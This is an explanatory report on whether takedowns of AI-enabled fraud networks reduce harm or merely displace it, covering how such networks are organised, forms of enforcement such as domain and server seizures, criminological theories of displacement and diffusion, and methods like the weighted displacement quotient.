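# Do takedowns of AI-enabled fraud networks reduce harm or move it elsewhere?

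## What a takedown removes from an AI-enabled fraud network

Online fraud uses websites, messages or calls to trick people into giving up money, or the passwords and card details that give access to it. Much of it is organised, with different people finding victims, talking to them, building websites, renting out tools or laundering the proceeds. In AI-enabled fraud, AI systems do part of this work, such as writing messages, building fake sites, imitating faces or voices, or choosing victims.

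Police, courts and technology companies respond to AI-enabled fraud networks largely with takedowns, removing web addresses, servers or accounts after finding them in criminal use. By the time anyone looks for a site, somebody has usually lost money to it. What a takedown achieves depends on which part of the network it removes and how easily the offenders can replace that part.

### The layers of a fraud network

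A network needs a supply of victims, which it can find by buying advertisements or by searching stolen data for people worth approaching. AI helps with both. Anthropic (2025) found that one criminal had used its AI model Claude to analyse logs of stolen data and build profiles of the people in them. In Brooklyn, Facebook advertisements for a fake investment scheme carried an AI-made deepfake video of Elon Musk, according to Brooklyn Paper.

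The network then needs people to talk to victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, whose members used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles and investment experts and to write and translate messages on WhatsApp and Telegram. Some operators built a romance before mentioning cryptocurrency or gold, while others posed as police officers and demanded fines.

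AI can also supply the voice on a call. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people who allegedly used AI-generated voices and faces to impersonate executives and lawyers and get employees to transfer company money. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) puts the alleged theft at $129 million. The indictment covers more than a year and a half and thousands of targeted companies, and the victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California and a pet food company in Florida, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*.

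Many schemes also need a fake site. In phishing, the site imitates a bank or another trusted organisation and captures visitors' login details. In investment fraud, it imitates a trading platform, and the victim watches an invented balance grow. Members of the Cambodian network used ChatGPT to make a fake cryptocurrency trading interface, and they generated images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations.

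A site needs hosting, which is a computer to run on, and usually a domain, the web address that people type or click. Companies called registrars sell domains. Instead of buying these, criminals can hide a page on a website they have broken into. *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime*, a 2016 interview study by Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson, reports an estimate that about 80% of phishing attacks used such compromised sites, with the rest split evenly between free and paid hosting. The estimate is ten years old and comes from a single takedown company. Some criminals also use a botnet, a network of infected computers under one operator's control, to send messages or hide where a site really is.

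A fraud network often stores the data it collects in a back end behind the pages that victims see. One fraud ring kept stolen bank logins in a web panel of this sort and took more than $28 million from US victims in unauthorised transfers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Seizure of Stolen-Password Database*. A network also needs hosting and domains, which it buys, rents or steals. AI has no obvious part in either.

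Few fraudsters have to build all this themselves. Phishing-as-a-service is the rental of ready-made tools and hosting for stealing logins or payment details, and similar rental markets exist for other frauds. These markets lower the skill a beginner needs, according to the security company Bitdefender, which draws on the 2026 threat assessment by the international police organisation INTERPOL (2026). Some of the rented products use AI. Anthropic's cases from 2025 include a romance scam bot and a service that supplied synthetic identities. A customer of such a service may never open an account with an AI company, which limits what that company can learn about them.

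Conversation at this scale still requires people. INTERPOL estimates that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide are involved in scam centres, sites where many workers carry out online fraud, and that many of them are trafficking victims forced to work. AI helps with the office work. Users in the Cambodian network used ChatGPT to make job advertisements that promised flights, meals and visas, to translate messages between staff, and to document matters that appeared to concern recruitment and discipline. They also kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions.

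The last layer is cashing out, which means moving stolen money to where neither the victim's bank nor the police can reach it. INTERPOL found that fraud networks increasingly work with specialist launderers. Some of these deals go through guarantee marketplaces, online markets that hold deposits so that criminals who do not trust each other can trade laundering services, stolen data and fraud tools. There is little public evidence of AI use at this layer. The nearest example in Anthropic's 2025 cases is an AI-powered "carding store", which sells stolen payment card details.

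### Forms of enforcement

Each form of enforcement reaches some of these layers and misses others.

| Form | Who carries it out | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Host removal | Hosting companies, usually at the request of a bank or a specialist takedown firm | Fake sites |
| Domain seizure | Police or companies, usually with a court order | Web addresses |
| Redirecting traffic | Police, technology companies | Web addresses, and the link between a botnet and its operator |
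| Server seizure | Police, often through a force in another country | Hosting, stored data, software |
| Account bans | AI, messaging and social media companies | Victim-finding, messages, AI tools |
| Arrests | Police and prosecutors | People in any layer |
| Asset freezes | Courts, prosecutors, banks, cryptocurrency companies | Cashing out |

Most website takedowns don't involve a judge. A bank, or a firm it hires, sends a notice to the hosting company, which can delete the page because fraud breaks its terms of service. Hutchings and colleagues interviewed 24 people in this business, who between them had taken part in roughly 1.3 million takedowns. Commercial takedown firms accounted for 78% of these, the organisations being impersonated for 20%, and UK police for about 0.25%. Hutchings and colleagues offer these figures from a small sample as an illustration, but the gap is large enough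 to show that the operations that reach the news are unusual.

In a domain seizure, a company or the police take control of a web address, usually by court order. One UK officer told Hutchings and colleagues that registrars asked for an order in about 80% of police requests. After the seizure, the address may stop working or send visitors to a notice explaining what happened. Either way, the server behind the address keeps running unless someone takes it offline separately.

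The notice page on a seized site can warn people who are still sending money. The Cyber Post reported that after Brooklyn prosecutors seized a group of fake investment sites in 2024, people who were still paying into them saw the notice and phoned the prosecutors' office. The notice gave them a chance to stop paying, regardless of what the scammers did next.

Police can also redirect traffic, which is particularly useful against botnets. Infected computers regularly contact certain addresses for instructions. If police take over those addresses and point them to their own server, the computers connect to that server instead and the operator loses contact with them. Each computer stays infected until someone cleans it.

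Seizing the server itself yields more, including evidence, but is slow. When the server is abroad, police must ask a foreign force to preserve the data, obtain a warrant and collect the hardware. UK officers told Hutchings and colleagues that this could take three months, and that they reserved such seizures for cases with substantial damage or high intelligence value.

AI companies can ban accounts without a foreign warrant. OpenAI acted against the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp. It banned the accounts, passed technical indicators to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the same people to return. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports similar action against scams, among other misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026. A ban removes a tool but leaves the workers, the victims' phone numbers and the bank accounts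 in place, and other AI models remain available.

Companies and police sometimes act together. When US authorities seized a fake investment domain that scammers at the Tai Chang compound in Burma had used, technology companies voluntarily disabled scammers' accounts, according to the US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Announces Seizure of Fake Cryptocurrency Investment Domain*.

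Arrests remove people from a fraud network, but the legal process is slow. In the $129 million impersonation case, police arrested one suspect in Spain in June 2026, another there in August and a third in the United Kingdom in September. All three extradition requests were still pending in November, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Police also tend to arrest whoever they can reach. INTERPOL reports that police regularly shut down scam centres while the leaders stay hidden behind intermediaries and shell companies.

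Of these measures, an asset freeze has the most direct chance of returning some money to victims. INTERPOL runs a stop-payment mechanism, I-GRIP, for this purpose. In September 2026, US authorities moved against Xinbi Guarantee, a guarantee marketplace, and restrained $52 million in laundered cryptocurrency in a single day, according to the US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026).

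### The Brooklyn operation of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, the Brooklyn District Attorney, Eric Gonzalez, announced that his office and the FBI had seized and disrupted 241 domains and 112 servers. *Brooklyn DA's office disrupts crypto scam targeting Russian community* (Greig, 2026) describes how the fraud worked. Russian speakers in Brooklyn answered Facebook advertisements for investments. An "adviser" phoned them, helped them open cryptocurrency accounts and guided them through transfers to what looked like a trading platform. When they tried to withdraw their money, the platform locked them out and the scammers demanded further fees and taxes.

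During its three-year inquiry, the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office announced in June 2024 that it had seized 70 domains. *Brooklyn District Attorney Eric Gonzalez Announces Seizure of 70 Domains* (2024) reports that more than 20 Brooklyn residents had lost over $1 million through that scheme. The office later reported that investigators had also seized the scammers' mail server, extracted the addresses of everyone the scammers were writing to, and emailed warnings to more than 1,200 victims. Gonzalez said he chose disruption because stolen funds usually leave the country quickly and are often impossible to recover.

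Over two years, the office disrupted or seized about 400 domains in cases of this type, but new scam sites kept appearing quickly. So the 2026 operation targeted the back-end servers in Europe, with search warrants in several countries.

The servers were probably the more valuable part of the seizure. They held victims' information, data for the websites and the software that ran the operation. They also exposed a second fraud, in which the scammers contacted the same victims weeks later and offered to recover their lost cryptocurrency for a fee. Replacing a working back end and a list of people who have already paid once should cost more than buying a new domain, which is cheap. That holds only if the scammers had no copy elsewhere, and nobody outside the network can be sure they didn't.

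Much else remained in place. Greig reports no arrests, so the callers and organisers could presumably keep working. The operation did not block Facebook advertising as a way to reach new victims. Authorities recovered about $300,000, while the office believes victims lost millions.

AI's role is uncertain, and Greig does not mention it. The deepfake of Musk appeared in the adverts that the office investigated earlier. Some of the sites seized in 2026 also referred to Musk, but that isn't evidence that they used AI. The operation is a good example of how a takedown works on a fraud network, but it shows little that is specific to AI.

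### Ending, delaying, moving or worsening crime

A takedown has reduced harm if people suffer less afterwards than they would have if nobody had intervened. This comparison has to count every place, method and target the offenders could have turned to.

In an invented example, a network runs 100 fake sites and takes $100,000 a week from victims. Police seize all 100 sites. Without the seizure, victims would have lost $1 million over the next ten weeks.

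- The operators give up. Victims keep the whole $1 million.
- The operators need two weeks to rebuild and then carry on as before. Victims keep $200,000.
- The operators switch at once to victims in another country and earn the same amount. Nobody is better off overall, although anyone who watches only the original 100 sites will see complete success.
- The operators switch to a scheme that takes $120,000 a week. Victims lose $200,000 more than they would have without the seizure.

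The number of seized domains is 100 every time.

Criminologists call the move to other victims displacement. They have also found the reverse, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls beyond the intended target. One interviewee told Hutchings and colleagues that the copies that replaced The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, often infected visitors with malware, leaving users worse off than with the original. Takedowns can also hurt bystanders. When a phishing page sits on a hacked business website, some hosting companies delete the entire site, so the owner loses the website as well as being hacked.

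Another problem with takedown counts is that organisations count different things. Hutchings and colleagues found that some might count the requests they sent rather than the sites that came down, or treat every distinct link as a separate website even when all the links led to one page. Some might also count a returning site as a new takedown. Failed takedowns then raise the total, so the police can seize more domains each year while a network replaces every site it loses and the fraud continues at the same rate.

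The 400 earlier Brooklyn domains and the 241 from October 2026 fit that story, but they would also fit if each seizure delayed the scammers by a few weeks and kept some people from losing their savings. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know how many people lost money before and after each seizure and how much they lost, including people outside Brooklyn whom the same offenders might have reached instead.

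## Theories of why offenders move, adapt or stop

Investigators need some idea of where to look before they can count the people a blocked fraudster reaches elsewhere. Since the 1970s, criminologists have studied how blocked offenders respond, mostly with burglars, robbers and car thieves in mind. Much of the theory developed around situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks and cameras to make crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding, without trying to change the people who commit them. Taking down a website works similarly, because it removes one way of getting money but leaves the fraudster free and still motivated to find another.

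### Six forms of displacement

In 1976 the criminologist Thomas Reppetto described five ways a blocked offender might carry on: in another place, at another time, against another target, by another method, or by committing another type of crime. Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth in 1990: new offenders replace those who have quit or gone to prison. Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* (1995), credits Reppetto with bringing the term "displacement" into criminology but notes that he never fully defined it.

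*e-Crime Solutions and Crime Displacement* (Smith, Wolanin and Worthington, 2003) applies all six forms of displacement to electronic crime. *Mythbuster*, a guide from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), illustrates most of them with pickpockets.

| Form | Pickpockets at a train station | Online fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | They move to a busy bus station | Card fraudsters turn to countries with weaker card security |
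| Temporal | They wait for the police patrol to end | Fraudsters debit a company's account at night, when nobody is there to check |
| Target | They turn from students to older people | Fraudsters leave large firms alone and go after small businesses |
| Tactical | They distract victims instead of robbing them unnoticed | Fraudsters make many small transactions that fall below a bank's threshold for checks |
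| Offence | They take up shoplifting | A fraud group moves into the drug trade |
| Perpetrator | A newcomer works the station after police arrest the regulars | A newcomer copies an arrested fraudster's scheme after reading about it in a chat room |

Smith and colleagues offered most of their examples as possibilities because in 2003 they had no empirical evidence on whether electronic crime moved in these ways. They thought temporal displacement was unlikely in most cases, since people can use computers at any hour.

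The sixth form is disputed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police, treats it as replacement rather than displacement, because displacement should mean a change offenders make to keep offending. Victims have no reason to care about the difference, but it matters to police because someone who rents a phishing kit is easy to replace, while the person who wrote it may not be.

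Barnes points out that displacement can look impossible, inevitable or anything in between, depending on how it is defined. In a 1984 study of burglars, Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright counted an offender as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day. By that rule, a fraudster who loses a fake bank site on Monday and opens another on Thursday has not been displaced. At the other extreme, a definition could count anyone who ever offends again as displaced.

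Whether a change of method counts as displacement also depends on the offenders' motive. Between 1978 and 1981, a wave of cheque fraud spread through Toronto and Quebec after banks relaxed their rules for cashing cheques. Most of the offenders were already professional credit-card fraudsters, who switched because cheque fraud was more lucrative. This was not displacement, because nobody had blocked credit-card fraud, but someone who saw only the crime figures could easily have mistaken it for displacement.

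### Whether blocked crime has to reappear

The pessimistic view of prevention rests on an argument about motivation:

1. People offend because of psychological, economic or other pressures that exist whether or not a particular opportunity does.
2. A lock or a takedown leaves those pressures as they were.
3. A blocked offender can find another opportunity.
4. So the offender commits some other crime instead, and the total stays about the same.

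Gabor's *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (1981) describes a hydraulic model of crime, in which prevention can deflect offending but not eliminate it. Few criminologists seem to have defended the model in this strong form. Barnes looked for supporters in the recent literature and found the argument set out almost entirely by people who wanted to refute it, although some practitioners used it against prevention projects. The model also implies, implausibly, that a city could remove every lock, alarm and guard without any rise in crime.

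Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke started from the offender's decisions instead. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the features of a crime that make it more or less attractive to a particular offender, such as its payoff, its risks and the skill it takes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Offenders choose crimes for what they expect to gain, and weigh this against effort and risk.
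2. Crimes differ in these properties, and offenders differ in what they want and can do.
3. Prevention makes one crime less attractive and leaves the alternatives as they were.
4. An offender switches only if an alternative offers a similar reward for similar effort and risk, and is within their skills.
5. So displacement may be total, partial or absent, depending on the alternatives.

Germany's motorcycle helmet laws are a standard illustration. After they came in, motorcycle thefts fell, and car and bicycle thefts did not rise substantially. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), suggest that cars and bicycles were poor substitutes because neither offers the thrill of a motorcycle, cars may be harder to steal, and bicycles don't go as far.

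This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. If car theft had risen, a criminologist could have explained that too, since cars and motorcycles both have engines and can both get a thief home. The theory is informative only if someone states in advance which alternatives an offender would accept.

The hydraulic model assumes that offenders have an acceptable alternative, while Cornish and Clarke treat whether one exists as something to find out. Gabor noted that displacement is also what you'd expect from a rational offender responding to changed incentives. So a fraudster may be back online the next morning just because returning was easy, and the quick return is not evidence of a compulsion to commit fraud. To tell the two explanations apart, police would have to make returning harder and see whether the fraudster still did it.

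The criminologist John Eck proposed that offenders are less likely to switch to an alternative the further it is from what they know, an idea he called familiarity decay. In 1990 Gabor suggested that offenders would first try the same crime in a new location, then a new target or method, and only as a last resort a different type of crime. If that is right, a fraudster who loses a website will usually look for another website before considering burglary.

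### When displacement is an improvement

Barr and Pease argued that some displacement is benign. For example, a robber who turns to petty theft still commits crimes, but they do less harm. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a numerical example in which a project prevents 100 crimes in one area but displaces 50 to another, leaving 50 fewer crimes overall.

Barr and Pease also saw a benefit in crime spreading more evenly, for instance from a heavily victimised neighbourhood to a quieter one. That is a judgement about fairness, since the total harm could stay the same. In fraud, who the new victims are matters a good deal. A thousand people who each lose $50 together lose as much as one pensioner who loses $50,000, but most of them will recover much more easily.

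Displacement is malign when it makes the harm worse. Smith and colleagues worried that better identity checks would lead criminals to force passwords out of people, noting that robbers had already kidnapped people and made them withdraw money from cash machines. They also pointed out that only large organisations could afford the best fraud detection at the time. If this detection pushed fraud onto small businesses, the losses would fall on firms less able to bear them.

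According to Roman and Farrell's summary, Barr and Pease concluded from this that governments could deliberately deflect crime into forms that do less harm to society. That is difficult to apply to a takedown, because police who seize a site have little control over what its operators do next. But when choosing targets, police could leave a low-value scam for later if its operators seem likely to turn to something more harmful.

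### Benefits beyond the target

Clarke and Weisburd coined the term "diffusion of benefits" and proposed two mechanisms for it. The benefits of a measure can spread to places, people, types of crime or periods of time that it did not originally cover.

One theory is that offenders are deterred because they overestimate their chance of getting caught. A bus company in the north of England put working cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. Staff had taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and the cameras had led to some well-publicised arrests of young vandals. The children knew that some buses had cameras but not which ones.

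The other is discouragement, in which offenders decide that a crime is no longer worth the effort, even if it is no riskier than before. On one British housing estate, burglars often broke into homes to steal the cash from coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention project replaced the meters, but only in homes that burglars had already hit. The risk of burglary fell across the whole estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash.

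Clarke and Weisburd acknowledge that none of these studies was designed to measure diffusion. Researchers noticed it by accident, and the explanations for it are largely guesses about what offenders were thinking.

Fear of arrest and frustration with unreliable services could both lead people to stop committing online fraud. When police seize the servers of a phishing service, its customers may not know whether the records identify them. Some may stop out of fear even if the police have no evidence against them. Others may not worry about arrest but give up because they are tired of paying for services that disappear.

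Deterrence of this kind depends on offenders hearing about the operation and misjudging its reach. After the phone company introduced caller ID in parts of New Jersey, annoying phone calls fell by about 20%. Only 1 to 2% of customers had a device, but callers usually couldn't tell who did, so they were also deterred from calling people without one. Lawrence Sherman, who studied police crackdowns, proposed keeping offenders uncertain by moving short crackdowns around at random. Police could do something similar with takedowns by varying which services they target and when.

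Online offenders may recognise a bluff faster than schoolchildren on a bus, though. Smith and colleagues described hackers using chat rooms to share new methods and targets around the world. Such chat rooms could spread panic after a seizure and, a few weeks later, the news that nobody had been arrested. Clarke and Weisburd found very little research on how offenders judge publicity about enforcement, so theory alone can't show which effect would be stronger.

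Crime can fall before a measure starts if offenders think it is already in force. In 2002 Smith, Clarke and Pease searched published research for examples of these anticipatory benefits. They compared the benefits with the results of the Hawthorne factory studies. As social scientists usually tell the story, workers in those studies produced more whether managers made the lights brighter or dimmer, because they were responding to the attention.

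Police usually keep a takedown secret until the day, so the operators of the seized service have little chance to react in advance. But after one seizure, the operators of similar services may close or lie low because they expect to be next. If police then seize one of those services, a researcher who treats activity in the quiet weeks before the second seizure as normal will underestimate the whole campaign's effect.

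### Adaptation as an arms race

When offenders are displaced, they mostly switch to something they can already do, but given more time they can learn new methods. The criminologist Paul Ekblom describes the result as an arms race in which designers add a protection, offenders find a way round it and designers have to respond, while new technology keeps changing what both can do. Smith and colleagues give the example of credit cards, which were partly a way to prevent the theft of cash but gave criminals a reason to steal card details.

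If takedowns are part of an arms race, their effect should shrink as offenders adapt to them. A study that covers the month after the first big seizure could find a large effect that no later seizure repeats. Takedowns may also remove careless operators first and leave the careful ones with less competition. But adapting takes time. An operator who spends half the week protecting servers has less time to steal, which is a benefit even if the service never goes offline.

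Barnes warned that when a measure disrupts only one small part of a crime, offenders can learn an alternative at their own pace and may end up knowing more ways to offend. He recommended forcing as many changes on them as possible, so that giving up looks easier than starting again. Seizing a single domain is about the smallest disruption police can cause. Seizing it together with the back end, the accounts and the money would be closer to what Barnes recommended, but his argument is theoretical and he did not test it.

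### Predictions for online fraud

Rational choice theory gives a simple test for whether a fraudster will rebuild after a takedown. Let *c* be the cost of replacing what the police removed, *g* the extra money the fraudster makes per day compared with their best alternative, and *d* the number of days they expect to have before the next takedown. Rebuilding pays if

*g* × *d* > *c*.

A hypothetical fraudster makes $200 a day more from a fake bank site than from anything else they could do. After a takedown, a new domain and a copy of the page cost $50, which the fraudster earns back in six hours. Police would have to remove every new site faster than that to make rebuilding unprofitable. If a takedown instead destroys something that costs $10,000 to replace, the fraudster needs 50 days to earn that back, and another takedown after 30 days would leave them with a $4,000 loss.

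So police can raise the cost of rebuilding or shorten the time between takedowns, and each makes the other more effective. AI may counteract these efforts if it makes rebuilding cheaper. The calculation leaves out the risk of prison and assumes that fraudsters can guess when the police will return, which they often can't. A very cautious fraudster might also quit when rebuilding would be profitable, and an overconfident one might rebuild when it wouldn't be.

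The theory also assumes that the person doing the work has a choice. A trafficked worker in a scam centre doesn't weigh up rewards and risks. The theory applies to the managers, who may be especially reluctant to stop. They have to house and guard their workers even when the website is down, so every idle day costs them money. According to EUCPN, organised crime groups in general have more money, knowledge and contacts than an occasional thief, and find it easier to move to another region or country.

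Displacement should be more likely when offenders can relocate easily, when close substitutes exist for the tools they lose, and when demand persists. Brooklyn prosecutors faced a stream of new sites after their earlier seizures, which suggests that domains are easy to replace. A fraudster who loses one phishing kit can rent another that does nearly the same job, and renting removes much of the need for skill. As long as thousands of people want to rent tools for stealing logins, someone has a reason to supply them, even if the police arrest the previous supplier. Smith and colleagues added that online offenders work remotely and anonymously, with technology that they can easily adapt to get round new controls.

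Other conditions should limit displacement, and most of them concern relationships between criminals. A phishing service needs customers who believe that it works and that its owner won't cheat them. After a seizure, the owner can put the software on a new server but can't be sure that the customers will follow. If the service reappears at a new address, they have to wonder whether it is run by the same owner, an impostor or the police. Some will go to a competitor, which is still displacement for the victims, but others may give up after losing their deposits.

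A shortage of skills or suppliers also limits offenders' ability to adapt. In a Canadian study from the 1990s, Frédérick Mativat and Pierre Tremblay found that criminals who altered stolen credit cards had not moved into counterfeiting when the technology became available. The counterfeiters were largely different people, with specialised skills such as making holograms. Smith and colleagues concluded that offenders need the right abilities and contacts before they can use a new opportunity. A fraud network that loses its only trusted money launderer may therefore struggle for longer than one that loses 100 domains.

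Mistrust slows fraud networks down whenever they have to replace a partner or service. If police close a guarantee marketplace, a network that needs a new launderer has to risk its money with a stranger or do business only with people it already knows. The disruption should last until another marketplace earns enough trust to take over, which may not take long if one already exists.

Under these conditions, different takedowns should have different effects. The same fraud should return quickly, with little change, after a domain seizure alone. Arresting one customer of a phishing service should make almost no difference to the total amount of fraud, since others can rent the same tools. Losing a customer base, a skilled developer or a trusted marketplace should interrupt offenders for longer and lead some to quit. Observers who watched for only a week could easily mistake one of these outcomes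 for another.

### What counts as a place online

Much of the theory about street crime depends on place. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48* explains that offenders may find it hard to move because easy opportunities are limited and targets are concentrated in certain locations. A pickpocket, for example, needs a crowd, and a city has only so many crowded stations. Applying this to online fraud requires identifying what limits fraudsters' opportunities in the same way.

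A domain is a poor takedown target in this kind of fraud. In the Brooklyn case, an "adviser" led victims to a fake trading platform. The adviser can send the next victim to a different address, and can still find people on Facebook. A domain matters more to a criminal business that needs repeat customers, because they know the address and may not find the new one.

A host is a little more like a place, since a seizure can take the records and software an operator keeps there. But an operator with a backup can move to any similar computer. When a phishing kit or an AI account stops working and fraudsters switch to another, the displacement is tactical, because tools are not really places. Tools still matter, because one popular kit can serve many fraudsters who have never met.

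A criminal market should be harder to replace than a domain. Buyers go there because the sellers are there, and the sellers stay for the buyers. Traders also build up reputations that may be worth nothing elsewhere, and no trader can recreate the market alone. But if most traders agree on where to go next, they can all move within days, which would be difficult for a neighbourhood's drug dealers.

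The unit a study counts can determine its result. Suppose police seize a domain, and the same gang uses the same server to defraud the same kind of victim from a new domain. A researcher who counts domains will report complete displacement, while one who counts gangs or markets will report no displacement, only a brief interruption.

Distance causes a similar difficulty. After a police crackdown on one street, researchers can check whether burglaries have moved a few blocks away. The weighted displacement quotient, a common measure of displacement, compares a targeted area with the area next to it. A seized domain has no adjacent area, so researchers have to decide which other services, methods and victims count as nearby.

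## Experiments and reviews from street crime, and how displacement is measured

When police crack down on a city block, researchers know roughly where to look for displaced crime, so they can count offences on the surrounding blocks before and after. They have done this in hundreds of tests and usually found little displacement. But their methods are much better at detecting crime that moves to nearby blocks than crime that changes its method or spreads across a whole city, and online fraud can easily do both.

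### Target, buffer and control

A basic displacement study compares three areas. The target area gets an intervention, such as extra policing or better locks. The buffer area surrounds the target and is where displaced offenders would most likely go. The control area is similar to the target but far enough away that the intervention shouldn't affect it, so it gives an idea of what would have happened anyway.

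In 2003 Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson combined the three into the weighted displacement quotient. Let *A* be the number of crimes in the target area, *B* the number in the buffer and *C* the number in the control area, with 0 for the period before the intervention and 1 for the period after it. Then

WDQ = (*B*1/*C*1 − *B*0/*C*0) / (*A*1/*C*1 − *A*0/*C*0).

The denominator is the change in the target relative to the control, and the numerator is the change in the buffer relative to the control. Suppose crimes in the target fall from 200 to 120, crimes in the buffer rise from 100 to 110, and crimes in the control stay at 1,000.

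- Buffer: 110/1,000 − 100/1,000 = 0.01
- Target: 120/1,000 − 200/1,000 = −0.08
- WDQ: 0.01 / −0.08 = −0.125

The target had 80 fewer crimes and the buffer had 10 more, so an eighth of the reduction was displaced to the buffer and the net reduction was 70 crimes. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* explains how to read other values.

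| WDQ | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Diffusion of benefits, with a larger improvement in the buffer than in the target |
| Between 0 and 1 | Diffusion of benefits, smaller than the improvement in the target |
| 0 | No change in the buffer relative to the control |
| Between −1 and 0 | Displacement, smaller than the improvement in the target |
| Below −1 | Displacement that outweighs the improvement |

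These readings are valid only if the target improved. If crime rises in both the target and the buffer, the quotient is also positive, and a reader could mistake the failure for diffusion.

The trend in the control area can change the result a lot. Suppose that in the same example, crime in the control area had fallen from 1,000 to 900. Without the intervention, crime would then probably have fallen to 180 in the target and 90 in the buffer. The estimated effect in the target is therefore only 60 fewer crimes, the buffer has 20 more than expected, and the WDQ is −0.33. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* also gives a "total net effect", which adds up the crimes prevented in both areas. The fall in the control area reduces this total from 70 to 40.

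Offenders can also move into the control area, which makes an intervention look more effective than it was. If the target and control areas each have 100 crimes and a crackdown pushes 20 from the target to the control, the target will have 80 and the control 120. Comparing the two areas would then show a difference of 40 crimes, although the crackdown prevented none.

The quotient also has no margin of error. Crime counts vary by chance, and a buffer that averages 100 crimes a year will often have 10 more or 10 fewer. The displacement in the first example might therefore not be real.

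### Following the counts over time

A researcher who has only one count from before an intervention and one from after can't separate its effect from a trend that had already begun. An interrupted time series deals with this by comparing the counts after the intervention with those predicted from the earlier trend and the time of year.

For example, suppose that fraud reports in a country have been rising for years and always peak in December. Police seize a large fraud service in late November, and reports rise from 1,000 that month to 1,100 in December. If the trend and the usual December peak predicted 1,300, the seizure may have prevented 200 reports even though the total rose. The researcher can repeat the calculation for each later month to see how long the gap lasts.

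A study of the New York subway shows why the length of the follow-up matters. In April 1965 the city expanded its transit police from about 1,200 officers to more than 3,100 and put them on every train and in every station from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. The researchers, Jan Chaiken and colleagues, expected robbers to switch to the daytime. Instead, according to Hesseling's review *Displacement* (1994), robberies fell sharply by day as well as by night, but the benefit wore off after about eight months. A six-month follow-up would have missed that change.

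This method doesn't need a buffer, so researchers can use it online, where it is often unclear what counts as nearby. Its main weakness is that its estimate of the intervention's effect includes the effects of anything else that happened at the same time. If a bank introduced better login checks in the week of the seizure, the counts alone couldn't show which had worked. A comparison series, such as reports from a country that the seizure didn't affect, helps, but it has the same problem as a control area if the offenders move there.

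### Jersey City

Most researchers have looked for displacement as a secondary question, after showing that an intervention worked. In *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006) made it the main question of a study in Jersey City, New Jersey.

The researchers chose sites where displacement had a good chance of showing up. The surrounding streets had some crime, but not so much that an increase would go unnoticed, and no physical barrier kept offenders out of them. They also looked for crimes committed for money, assuming that these offenders would feel pressure to carry on. They ended up with an area of street prostitution and an area of drug dealing and violence. They dropped a third site, chosen for burglary, because the crime control measures there were inconsistent. Losing it matters here because burglary is probably the closest of the three to fraud.

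Police then put far more effort into the two target areas than a normal patrol would. At the prostitution site, they assigned two full-time officers, arrested clients in seven undercover operations, fenced off a wooded area and worked with groups that offered the women social services and drug treatment. At the drug site, a nine-officer task force replaced the usual two officers, and 21 repeat violent offenders faced fast-track prosecution. The researchers drew two rings of streets around each target. Police were to do nothing extra in these rings, and officers had to justify any arrest they made there.

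For *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010), twelve trained observers watched single blocks for 20 minutes at a time, about 6,100 times in all. Visible prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70% in the first month, from about three events per observation to one. It also fell in both surrounding rings, by between 38% and 64% after an adjustment for citywide trends. At the drug site, visible drug activity in the target area fell by 55% in the first month. It fell by 33% to 80% in the surrounding rings, but the numbers there were small enough that these declines could have been chance.

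The researchers also interviewed 98 people whom police had arrested in the target areas. Only three prostitutes (9.7%) and six people from the drug site (11.8%) said they had moved. Most offenders lived close to where they worked, and the prostitutes wanted to be near people who could help them if something went wrong. Drug dealers feared the competition elsewhere, and one said that dealing outside your own area is "how people get themselves killed."

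More often, offenders stayed and changed their methods. Some prostitutes arranged to meet clients in advance to avoid standing on the street, and several worked very late at night or very early in the morning. One tried to become a drug dealer but used the drugs herself and fell out with her supplier.

This is good evidence that the crackdowns didn't simply push street crime to nearby streets, but weaker evidence about the total amount of crime. Some of the fall in prostitution could be a move indoors, where observers on the street couldn't see it. The study had no comparison sites, only citywide calls to the police. The interviews may also understate movement, because people who had left the target area for good were less likely to be arrested there.

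The researchers suggest that the rings improved partly because offenders didn't know where the operation ended and partly because some of those who had offended there were off the streets. The second explanation matters for takedowns because seizing a server doesn't jail anyone.

### What the reviews counted

John Eck reviewed 33 studies of displacement in 1993 and found little or no displacement in 91% of them, and a substantial amount in only three. A year later Hesseling reviewed 55 publications, 49 that evaluated a crime prevention measure and six based on interviews with offenders. Twenty-two found no displacement, and six of those reported a diffusion of benefits. The other 33 found some displacement, but Hesseling concluded that none found it to be complete.

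Hesseling relied on the original researchers' conclusions, which were sometimes generous. After a police campaign in Washington, DC, reported offences fell by 4,039 in the city and rose by 1,818 in the suburbs. The researchers concluded that no crime had moved to the suburbs. They may have been right, but if the whole suburban increase had moved from the city, it would have offset 45% of the city's reduction.

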